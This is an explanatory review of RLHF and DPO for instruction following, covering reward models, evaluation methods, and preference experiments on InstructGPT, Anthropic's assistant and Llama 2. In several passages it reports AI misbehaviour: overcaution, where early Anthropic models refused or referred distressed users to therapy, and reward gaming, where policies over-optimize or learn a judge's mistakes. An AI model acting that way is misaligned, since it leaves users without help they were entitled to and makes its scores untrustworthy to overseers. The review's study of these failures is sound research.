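# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for instruction following in language models: what is established, and what carries over poorly to images, video and audio

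## How RLHF works and how instruction following is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of which of its outputs are better. People compare outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to summarizing text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a language model that continues whatever text it receives, into InstructGPT, which carries out written requests. ChatGPT followed later that year and made the method widely known.

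Instruction following means doing the task a user asks for and meeting the stated constraints, such as a length or a format. For example, a user might ask for a funny name for a time zone (the task) and want it in lower case (the constraint). A program can check that the name is in lower case, but a reader has to judge whether it is funny.

### Why a text predictor does not do what people ask

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this phase, called pretraining, it processes a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and training adjusts its parameters to give more probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. The loss on a text is the sum of $-\log p$ over its tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each one. This loss does not measure whether the model follows a user's instructions. On the web, a question may be followed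 by an answer or, as on an exam sheet, by another question, and a good predictor has to allow for both.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) notes that a pretrained model might continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. Lambert also prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush, then continued with an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. It could complete the sentence correctly but had not been trained to stop where a helpful answer would. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, described a similar failure in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to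 a six-year-old, might explain theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is guessing what a random web page would contain.

The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), calls the next-token objective "misaligned" with following instructions helpfully and safely, and adds that making a model bigger does not in itself fix this. Careful prompting helps somewhat. A few worked examples placed before the request make GPT-3 more likely to answer it, which suggests that much of the ability is already there. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) likewise describes RLHF as a process that "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do, and reports that it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Lambert thinks this picture still fits light training recipes but fits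 the newest models less well, since reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of their compute.

The disagreement matters for images and sound because, if feedback mostly selects among abilities a model already has, it cannot make up for a vision component that misses a detail in a picture.

### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

The standard pipeline has three stages, and InstructGPT is still the usual reference for it. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labelers, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Some prompts came from customers and others from the labelers themselves. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the pretrained model to imitate those answers. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but every example is a request followed by a response that fulfils it. Lambert credits this stage with teaching the question-and-answer format and the basics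 of instruction following.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the limits of imitation. Good demonstrations are expensive, and tone, politeness and creativity have no single correct answer for a model to copy. People often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. A comparison also gives the model an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration does not.

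### Stage two: the reward model

In the second stage, labelers ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues gathered rankings for 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

The link between that number and human choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the answer the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the one the labeler rejected. The predicted probability of the labeler's choice is

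$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is $\sigma(1.0) = 0.73$ and the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$. If the labeler had chosen the other answer, the same scores would have given that choice a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other and then reversed their order.

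Comparisons determine only the differences between the reward model's scores for answers to the same prompt, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Scores of 102 and 101 would produce the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0. Before the third stage, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also assumes that everyone judges quality on the same scale, but the labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models in the same project predicted the choices of labelers whose data was used in training 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. On this data, a reward model therefore predicts a person's choice about as well as another labeler would. That is impressive as prediction, but more than a quarter of the predictions are still wrong, and the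 next stage trains the language model to maximize the reward model's score.

### Stage three: training the policy

In the third stage, the SFT model becomes a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing outputs. The policy receives a prompt, writes a complete answer and gets one reward for the whole answer. The reward model does all the scoring, without labelers. OpenAI used 31,000 customer prompts in this stage.

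The aim is a high reward without too large a departure from the starting model. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the SFT model, which stays fixed as a reference. The policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

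averaged over prompts. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a single answer it comes down to the log-ratio: how much more probable the policy now makes the answer than the SFT model did.

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose $\beta = 0.02$. Answer A has a reward of 1.5 and a log-ratio of 30, so its net score is $1.5 - 0.02 \times 30 = 0.9$. Answer B has a reward of 1.2 and a log-ratio of 5, so its net score is higher, at $1.2 - 0.02 \times 5 = 1.1$. If $\beta$ were below 0.012, A would score higher. Long answers can accumulate a large penalty through many small shifts. A log-ratio of 30 means the policy makes A about ten trillion times as probable as the SFT model did, but over 100 tokens this takes only a 35% rise in the probability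 of each token.

The penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model because the reward model learned from answers that resembled the SFT model's own. Its scores are unreliable for very different answers, and a policy trained to maximize them will find answers whose scores are too high. Pushing the score up until the quality it is meant to measure falls is called over-optimization. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

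Text consists of discrete tokens, so the reward does not vary smoothly with the policy's output and ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples answers, compares each reward with the reward predicted by a separate value model, and raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored higher than predicted. PPO also limits how far the policy can move in one update. This limit is measured from the previous version of the policy, whereas the KL penalty is measured from the SFT model, so many small permitted updates can still add up to a large penalty. Ouyang and colleagues found that this training lowered performance on some public language benchmarks, and they reduced the drop by mixing in updates on pretraining text.

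Later recipes kept these parts and added to them. Lambert writes that Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, and then a short run of reinforcement learning with rewards from programs that check the output. By 2026 some developers train a set of specialist models, ten or more for DeepSeek V4, and merge their skills into one model. Because several kinds of training have shaped current assistants, their good behaviour is weak evidence about RLHF in particular.

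### Direct preference optimization from the same objective

PPO requires keeping several large models in memory and sampling from one of them throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed with a short derivation that the same objective leads to a much simpler procedure, direct preference optimization (DPO).

Start with a fixed prompt and a fixed reward function, and define a new distribution that takes the reference model and re-weights each answer by its reward:

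$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this distribution:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this expression into the RLHF objective cancels the reference model and leaves $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective for that reward.

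This is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can compute it. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ drops out. Now put the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $\ell(y)$ for the log-ratio of answer $y$, the same quantity that the KL penalty charges for. Substituting the difference into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

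$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big).$$

The policy's own log-ratios now replace the reward. Training needs only the stored comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later, with $\beta = 0.1$, the preferred answer has a log-ratio of 6 and the rejected one $-4$. The difference is 10, and multiplying it by 0.1 gives 1.0. The probability is then 0.73 and the loss 0.31, as in the reward-model example.

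Log-ratios of $-2$ and $-12$ would give the same loss. The preferred answer would then be about seven times less probable than at the start, but the loss would still have fallen because the rejected answer's probability fell further. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, observed this often when they trained models on preferences about images.

DPO and RLHF with a reward model share an objective, and in theory they are equivalent if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum. In practice they also differ in their training data, because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers while PPO keeps generating new ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that a separate reward model can work better when comparisons are scarce or the assumed preference model is wrong, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can capture the structure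 of the preferences.

### Feedback from models and from programs

The formulas do not depend on who made the comparisons, so in training with AI feedback, a language model supplies the preference labels and the rest of the pipeline can stay the same. Liu and colleagues cite Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI evaluator then chooses between pairs of new answers. These labels are cheap, but the reward model now estimates what the evaluator would choose, which matches human choice only as far as the evaluator does. Collecting more labels will average out random mistakes but will not remove a consistent bias, such as a preference for a certain style.

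Verifiable rewards don't depend on human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer passes a check and zero otherwise. The check might compare the final number in a mathematics problem with the correct answer or count the words in an essay. This reward is much less noisy than human judgement, but on a hard task almost every answer earns zero, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in this setting, scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt. If all of them fail, they receive the same score, and the group provides no signal for improvement.

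A more serious limit for instruction following is that the check is narrow. A program that rewards responses of more than 400 words also rewards 401 words of padding. Liu and colleagues therefore treat verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback, which they still consider necessary for helpfulness, tone and anything else that depends on context.

### Human judges, model judges and programs

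Researchers measure instruction following in much the same ways as they train it. The oldest measure is the human win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer one model's output to another's. It was the main measure for InstructGPT, and it is the only common measure that can account for the whole request, including what the user left unsaid. A model's win rate depends on the model it is compared against and on the judges' instructions. OpenAI told its labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The labelers also hadn't written the prompts themselves, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler reading only the prompt may misjudge what the user meant.

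A preference also reflects qualities other than instruction following. Labelers can prefer an answer because it is clearer or friendlier, even though it exceeds a word limit that the other answer meets. To separate these qualities, the InstructGPT team also asked labelers yes-or-no questions, including whether the output attempted the right task and whether it satisfied the constraints in the instruction. These questions measure instruction following more directly than the overall preference does.

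Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge. Lambert lists three early examples, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which used models such as GPT-4 to score responses. A model judge can score thousands of answers cheaply, including answers to open-ended requests, but if it misses factual errors or favours a certain style, the benchmark's scores will be wrong in the same way. This problem is worse when similar models provide both the training labels and the grades, because the policy can learn the judge's mistakes and receive high scores for them.

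A program can check some instructions without a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built the benchmark IFEval from instructions of this kind, such as a minimum word count, a required keyword or an answer entirely in lower case. Rerunning the test on the same answers gives the same verdicts, but some verdicts are wrong. If the instruction is to end an email with a given sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, the formatting marks can make a plain text match fail. A looser check that ignores such marks and also discards the first or last line will accept some correct answers that the strict check rejects, but it may also pass an answer that broke a word limit, because the discarded line held the excess words.

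Program checks don't test whether a response does the task correctly. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words, so a response that names the wrong person can still pass. Program checks also can't test instructions with no clear standard, such as "Write with a funny tone", an example from Zhou and colleagues. A model can therefore improve on human win rates and get worse on program checks, or the reverse, without the two results contradicting each other.

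### Three meanings of "RLHF transfers"

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, image, video or audio. Many models that accept images or speech are built from a text model, called the backbone. Developers add components for the new modality and then train the combined model further. The claim that RLHF "transfers" to such a model can mean three different things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

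Retention means that a model still follows instructions as it learned to in text after developers adapt it to another modality. For example, developers might take a text assistant that reliably answers in exactly two sentences when asked, and train it to accept speech. A tester can then check retention by making the same request aloud and counting the sentences. The model can pass this test even if nobody has collected human preferences about audio. If it fails, the cause may be the speech training rather than the original RLHF.

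Method transfer means that the RLHF procedure, or a relative such as DPO, works when researchers run it on data from the new modality. Wang and colleagues report a case where this is doubtful. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small model that reads images, with DPO on 10,000 comparisons of answers about pictures, and then repeated the training with every picture removed. On MMHalBench, a test for hallucination (content that the image does not support), the version trained without pictures did about as well, or slightly better. Although DPO had run normally on the image data, the training images had apparently contributed nothing to the score. A higher score after training is therefore poor evidence of method transfer unless someone has also tried the training without the new modality. The result comes from one small model and one benchmark, with GPT-4 as the judge, so it does not show that DPO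 generally fails on images.

Signal transfer is how useful preferences or reward models from text are in another modality. A researcher could test it by taking a reward model fitted to comparisons of written answers, using it to rank several descriptions of a photograph, and comparing its ranking with that of people who can see the photograph. The model might well identify the clearest description, or the one that kept to a requested length. But it reads only text, so if the most fluent description mentions a dog that is not in the photograph, the model has no way to detect the error.

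## Human preference experiments on text models

The basic evidence that RLHF improves text models comes from experiments in which people compared outputs and chose the ones they preferred. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the best-known of these between 2020 and 2022, on models far weaker than today's. Raters clearly preferred the models trained with RLHF. It is harder to tell how much of that preference was due to the reinforcement learning stage, because the most quoted result compares a model that went through every stage of training with one that was only pretrained.

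### Summaries of Reddit posts

Before OpenAI applied RLHF to general instructions, it tested the method on a single task, summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize posts from Reddit, where people often end long posts with a short summary. They kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and roughly two thirds of the posts were about relationships. They first used SFT to train the models to imitate the posters' summaries. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the researchers fitted a reward model to about 65,000 comparisons. Finally, they trained the SFT models against the reward model with PPO and a KL penalty.

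The team took a lot of care over the labels because labelers on an earlier project had rated its summaries highly and the researchers had not. Labelers went through paid training, asked questions in a shared chat room and got regular feedback. Before reading a post, they wrote down their interpretation of each summary, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post.

The main measure was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the poster's own. An RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters won 61% of these comparisons, while an SFT model ten times its size won 43%. Both had learned to imitate the same kind of summary and the SFT model was larger, so the RLHF model's lead must come from the preference stage. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. On a seven-point scale, labelers gave its summaries the top mark 45% of the time, compared with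 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries.

Part of the gain came from length, because the RLHF models wrote summaries near the upper end of the permitted range and labelers tended to prefer longer ones. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts a labeler's choice from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, then used it to predict choices between summaries of equal length. With this correction, the larger RLHF model's win rate against the posters' summaries fell by about five percentage points, to around 65%. Length explained about a third of the model's lead over the SFT model of the same size.

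The quality of the demonstrations is a bigger problem for interpreting the result. The SFT models imitated summaries by ordinary Reddit users, which seldom got top marks. The researchers spent thousands of hours of labelers' time on comparisons and none on writing better summaries for the SFT models to imitate. They acknowledge that training on better summaries would have been the fair test, but considered it too expensive. The experiment therefore shows that RLHF beats imitation of the available demonstrations, but not whether it would beat imitation of excellent ones.

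Another experiment helps show what reinforcement learning itself contributes. Researchers trained a series of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and labelers' judgments revealed over-optimization. As the penalty weakened, labelers liked the summaries more at first and then less, while the reward model kept predicting improvement. By the end, its predictions were the opposite of the labelers' choices.

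The other test used best-of-N sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. The SFT model generated many summaries of a post, the reward model scored them, and the researchers kept the one with the highest score. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality. On this task, then, the benefit seems to have come mostly from the reward model's ability to predict which summaries people prefer. PPO trained the policy to write such summaries directly, which removed the need to generate and score many candidates for each request.

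### The same models on news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the Reddit models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Because summaries from different models differed a lot in length, labelers rated each one on the seven-point scale instead of comparing pairs.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average quality (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
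| SFT on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Highlights from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5 (a Google model), trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model scored 0.84 points higher than the SFT model trained on the same Reddit posts, and came close to a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Length again explains some of the gain, because the RLHF summaries were 48 characters longer on average. The researchers' estimates of how quality varies with length for the two models put the effect of 48 characters at 0.2 to 0.4 points, which is at most half of the gain.

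The last row of the table shows that copying the first three sentences of an article beat every model and the human-written highlights too. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writers assumed that the reader had seen the headline, and in 10 they contained information that was not in the article. Nearly matching these highlights is therefore much less impressive than it sounds, but the RLHF model's lead over the SFT model does not depend on them.

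The 6.7B reward model also carried over to news summaries, where it agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). This early case of signal transfer was only from one kind of English text to another, and the reward model's input contained everything needed to judge the summary.

### InstructGPT against GPT-3

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to the wide range of requests made by OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues used the three-stage pipeline described earlier to train policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences somewhat better, but it trained less stably and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO.

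Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something, such as a story or an advertisement. Brainstorming and open-ended questions were the next largest groups. About a quarter of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint. For the final test, the researchers used prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data.

The best-known result is that labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time (±3 points). They preferred it 71% of the time (±4) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt, which puts worked examples before the request. The search for that prompt was reasonable but not exhaustive. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes,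 and they used the one with the highest reward model score. The drop from 85% to 71% suggests that much of plain GPT-3's deficit came from continuing the prompt instead of answering it.

The test may have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written these prompts for earlier InstructGPT models. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were much the same, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

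Labelers also answered the yes-or-no questions that measure instruction following more directly. InstructGPT attempted the right task more often than GPT-3 did, and it more often met explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less." On tasks where the answer should use only what is in the prompt, such as summarization, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's outputs and 41% of GPT-3's.

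Ouyang and colleagues also describe mistakes that remained. InstructGPT got worse when a prompt combined several constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and it had trouble writing a summary in a specified number of sentences. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect they caused this hedging by telling labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims, a preference the reward model then learned.

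### How much the preference stage added

Isolating the effect of reinforcement learning requires comparing InstructGPT with a model that had only SFT. The 1.3B result instead compares InstructGPT, which had both SFT and PPO, with GPT-3, which had neither, so the demonstrations used in SFT could in principle explain the whole difference.

For the largest models, Ouyang and colleagues report that labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175B SFT model 73.4% of the time (±2 points). This is the most useful number in the paper for judging RLHF, though people quote it far less often than the 1.3B result. The paper prints no equivalent for the 1.3B and 6B models. Its charts show their win rates against the 175B SFT model, but a clean estimate would need an SFT opponent of the same size. The researchers do report the same general order for their models, from least to most preferred: plain GPT-3, GPT-3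 with a few-shot prompt, SFT, and PPO.

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a rough estimate of how much each stage contributed to the 85% win rate over plain GPT-3. That win rate corresponds to a score difference of 1.7, and the 73.4% win rate over the SFT model corresponds to 1.0. The remaining 0.7 comes from the demonstrations and corresponds to the SFT model beating plain GPT-3 about 67% of the time. By this estimate, a little under three fifths of the improvement came from the preference stage and the rest from SFT.

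Real preferences do not follow the formula exactly, as another comparison in the same paper shows. The paper also evaluates the 175B GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks rephrased as instructions. This model won 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. From these two figures, the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. When labelers compared the two directly, InstructGPT won 78% (±4). The split between SFT and RLHF could easily be off by a similar amount.

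The FLAN model was trained on close to a million examples, and a similar model trained on T0, another public collection, did about as badly. Both lost to an SFT model trained on about 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the content of the public collections, which consist largely of tasks with easily graded answers. But classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted. The apparent benefit of RLHF therefore depends on how strong the SFT baseline is, which varies with its training data.

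The 73.4% also measures more than the effect of PPO. InstructGPT was trained with rankings on 33,000 prompts, which the SFT model never trained on, and its training took about twelve times as much computation. The SFT model in the comparison went through the demonstrations 16 times, while PPO started from a version that had gone through them twice with some pretraining text mixed in, although the researchers found that the choice of starting model made little difference. The figure is best read as the value of the whole preference stage, including the extra human work, when it follows a fairly small set of demonstrations. There is no reason to expect the same margin in a recipe like Tülu 3's, which used about a million SFT examples.

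### Preference training at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic obtained a similar result with a different procedure. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a 52-billion-parameter language model. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the crowdworker chose the more helpful one and continued the conversation from it. In other sessions, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

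The researchers started preference training from a model that they had trained, through context distillation, to behave as if a fixed set of example conversations preceded every prompt. They did not train it to imitate demonstrations written by labelers, as in InstructGPT's SFT stage. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF models to this starting model, which shows that preference training can produce a helpful assistant without such a stage. The experiment did not measure how much preference training would have added after one.

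In their most carefully controlled experiment, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it matters which models produce the replies that people compare. For about five weeks, they had retrained their models roughly weekly and had crowdworkers compare replies from the latest versions. The resulting models did better, but they had also used more data and improved settings. The researchers therefore trained two new models with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used about 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model. The other used about 15,000 of those comparisons, 15,000 of replies chosen by best-of-N sampling, and 15,000 of replies from models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model.

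A plausible explanation is that a reward model learns little about excellent replies from comparisons between mediocre ones. As the policy improves, it starts to produce replies better than nearly all those the reward model was trained on, and the scores become less reliable. Fresh comparisons provide examples of these better replies, but their outcomes are harder to predict. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for replies from the starting model, but only 67% for replies from the RLHF models.

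Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose conversations in which an assistant gives high-quality, honest answers. Crowdworkers preferred the RLHF model's replies to the writers' about 57% of the time. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, since the conversations may not represent real tasks and nobody was trying to make the model fail.

Training on preferences can pull a model away from what the user asked for. In an early version of the project, many models recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any distress. The researchers traced this to how they had collected the data on harm. Crowdworkers in those sessions picked the worse reply, so the comparisons showed what to avoid but contained few good answers to sensitive questions. A model could easily score well by refusing or by referring the user elsewhere. Training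 on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly fixed the problem.

Meta's results for Llama 2-Chat extend the pattern to a third developer. *Llama 2* (2023) includes a human evaluation in which raters compared the assistant with ChatGPT and other models on about 4,000 prompts. However, Meta used scores from models to track progress through the SFT versions and five rounds of RLHF. The assistant overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third round, according to Meta's own reward models. Meta's researchers acknowledge that these models, which had helped to train the assistant, may be biased in its favour. When GPT-4 judged the answers in randomized order, the advantage was smaller, though the latest version still won more than 60% of comparisons. These results are decent evidence that repeated rounds of the whole procedure improved the assistant, but they provide little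 evidence about reinforcement learning in particular, since the opponent was another company's finished product and each round brought new data as well as more training.

### The alignment tax

Preference training can make a model worse at other tasks, which researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on public benchmarks. The table shows the scores of the 175B models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher is better in every row.

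| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO caused most of the loss on the first three benchmarks. On reading comprehension, for example, SFT lowered the score by about four points and PPO by another fourteen. On HellaSwag, the whole loss appeared at the SFT stage. SFT also caused one of the largest drops without worked examples, lowering the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8 before any reinforcement learning. The alignment tax therefore comes partly from training on demonstrations.

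The pretraining mix used eight pretraining examples for every answer the policy wrote. It recovered most of the lost performance when the prompt included worked examples. Without them it recovered less, and the DROP score stayed at 15.2. Labelers liked the resulting models about as much as before.

The researchers also tried a seemingly simpler solution on the 1.3B model, using a stronger KL penalty to keep the policy close to GPT-3. Even with $\beta$ at 100 times its usual value, the benchmark scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the policy's answers to customer prompts, so it does not directly preserve the model's behaviour on other kinds of text, such as a French sentence to translate. The pretraining mix covers a much wider range of text.

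Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made their small models worse on most benchmarks, but their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved when the prompt had no worked examples and did about as well as before when it included some. None of these models had pretraining text mixed into RLHF. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because InstructGPT's largest model, at 175 billion parameters, got much worse without the pretraining mix. The two projects used different benchmarks, training data and starting models, and any of these could have affected the results. The safest reading is that the alignment tax depends on how the model is trained and that developers can usually reduce it, but they have to test for it.

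If a model that takes images or speech as input follows instructions less well than its text backbone, the new modality may not be the cause, because further training on text alone can also damage abilities that nobody was testing.

### Who did the rating

All of these results depend on the judgements of fairly small groups of paid raters, who often disagreed. Labelers agreed with one another 73% of the time on the summaries in the main Reddit test. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed at almost the same rate. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of conversations.

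Random disagreement among labelers lowers the better model's measured win rate. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and labelers make mistakes independently. If each labeler is right about 84% of the time, two labelers will agree 73% of the time, and a model whose outputs are truly better on 85% of prompts will win only about 74% of the comparisons. This kind of disagreement is therefore no reason to doubt that raters preferred InstructGPT.

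Mistakes that raters share are more worrying because they do not average out. For instance, Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. If the same or similar raters provide the training data and judge the final model, they will count such replies as an improvement.

OpenAI checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned the tastes of its own labelers. It hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. Their preferences were similar, and they also strongly favoured InstructGPT over GPT-3. In a separate test, OpenAI divided the training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% on the labelers used for training to 69.6% on the held-out group, the small drop mentioned earlier.

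These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on a few individuals, but they do not show that it holds for a much wider population. The second group came from the same hiring companies, and the five groups were all part of one screened team. Of the 19 labelers who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35 and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

The labelers could also misjudge what a customer wanted, since they did not know what the answer was for. The customers were an unusual group, because for most of the project OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. A high win rate shows that trained readers thought InstructGPT's answers suited the request, but it does not show whether the customers got what they needed.

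The instructions were also over 96% English. Ouyang and colleagues give a few examples in other languages, using prompts they selected to illustrate the behaviour. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more writing exercises in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Given the same request in Swedish, InstructGPT wrote the story mostly in English. The researchers did not measure how often either outcome occurred. The examples suggest that a model can apply what it learned about following instructions to input that was rare in its preference training, but may still miss a requirement as basic as the language of the answer.

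## Controlled comparisons of training methods

InstructGPT's 73% win rate over its SFT model reflects extra data, human work and computation as well as the training method. Later experiments are smaller but better controlled, because every method starts from the same demonstrations. In these experiments, preference training still beats imitation, but by less than in InstructGPT, and the gain depends heavily on who supplies the preference labels.

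### PPO against imitation in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small pretrained model from Meta, on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The resulting SFT model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and 16 crowdworkers picked the better answer in each pair. *AlpacaFarm* then tried several ways of using these comparisons to improve the SFT model. In the final test, crowdworkers compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model whose training had included PPO.

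| Model or method | Human win rate against Davinci003 (%) |
| --- | --- |
| LLaMA 7B, pretrained only | 6.5 |
| SFT model, then further SFT on the preferred answers | 37.9 |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7 |
| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7 |
| Best-of-1024 sampling | 50.7 |
| PPO | 55.1 |

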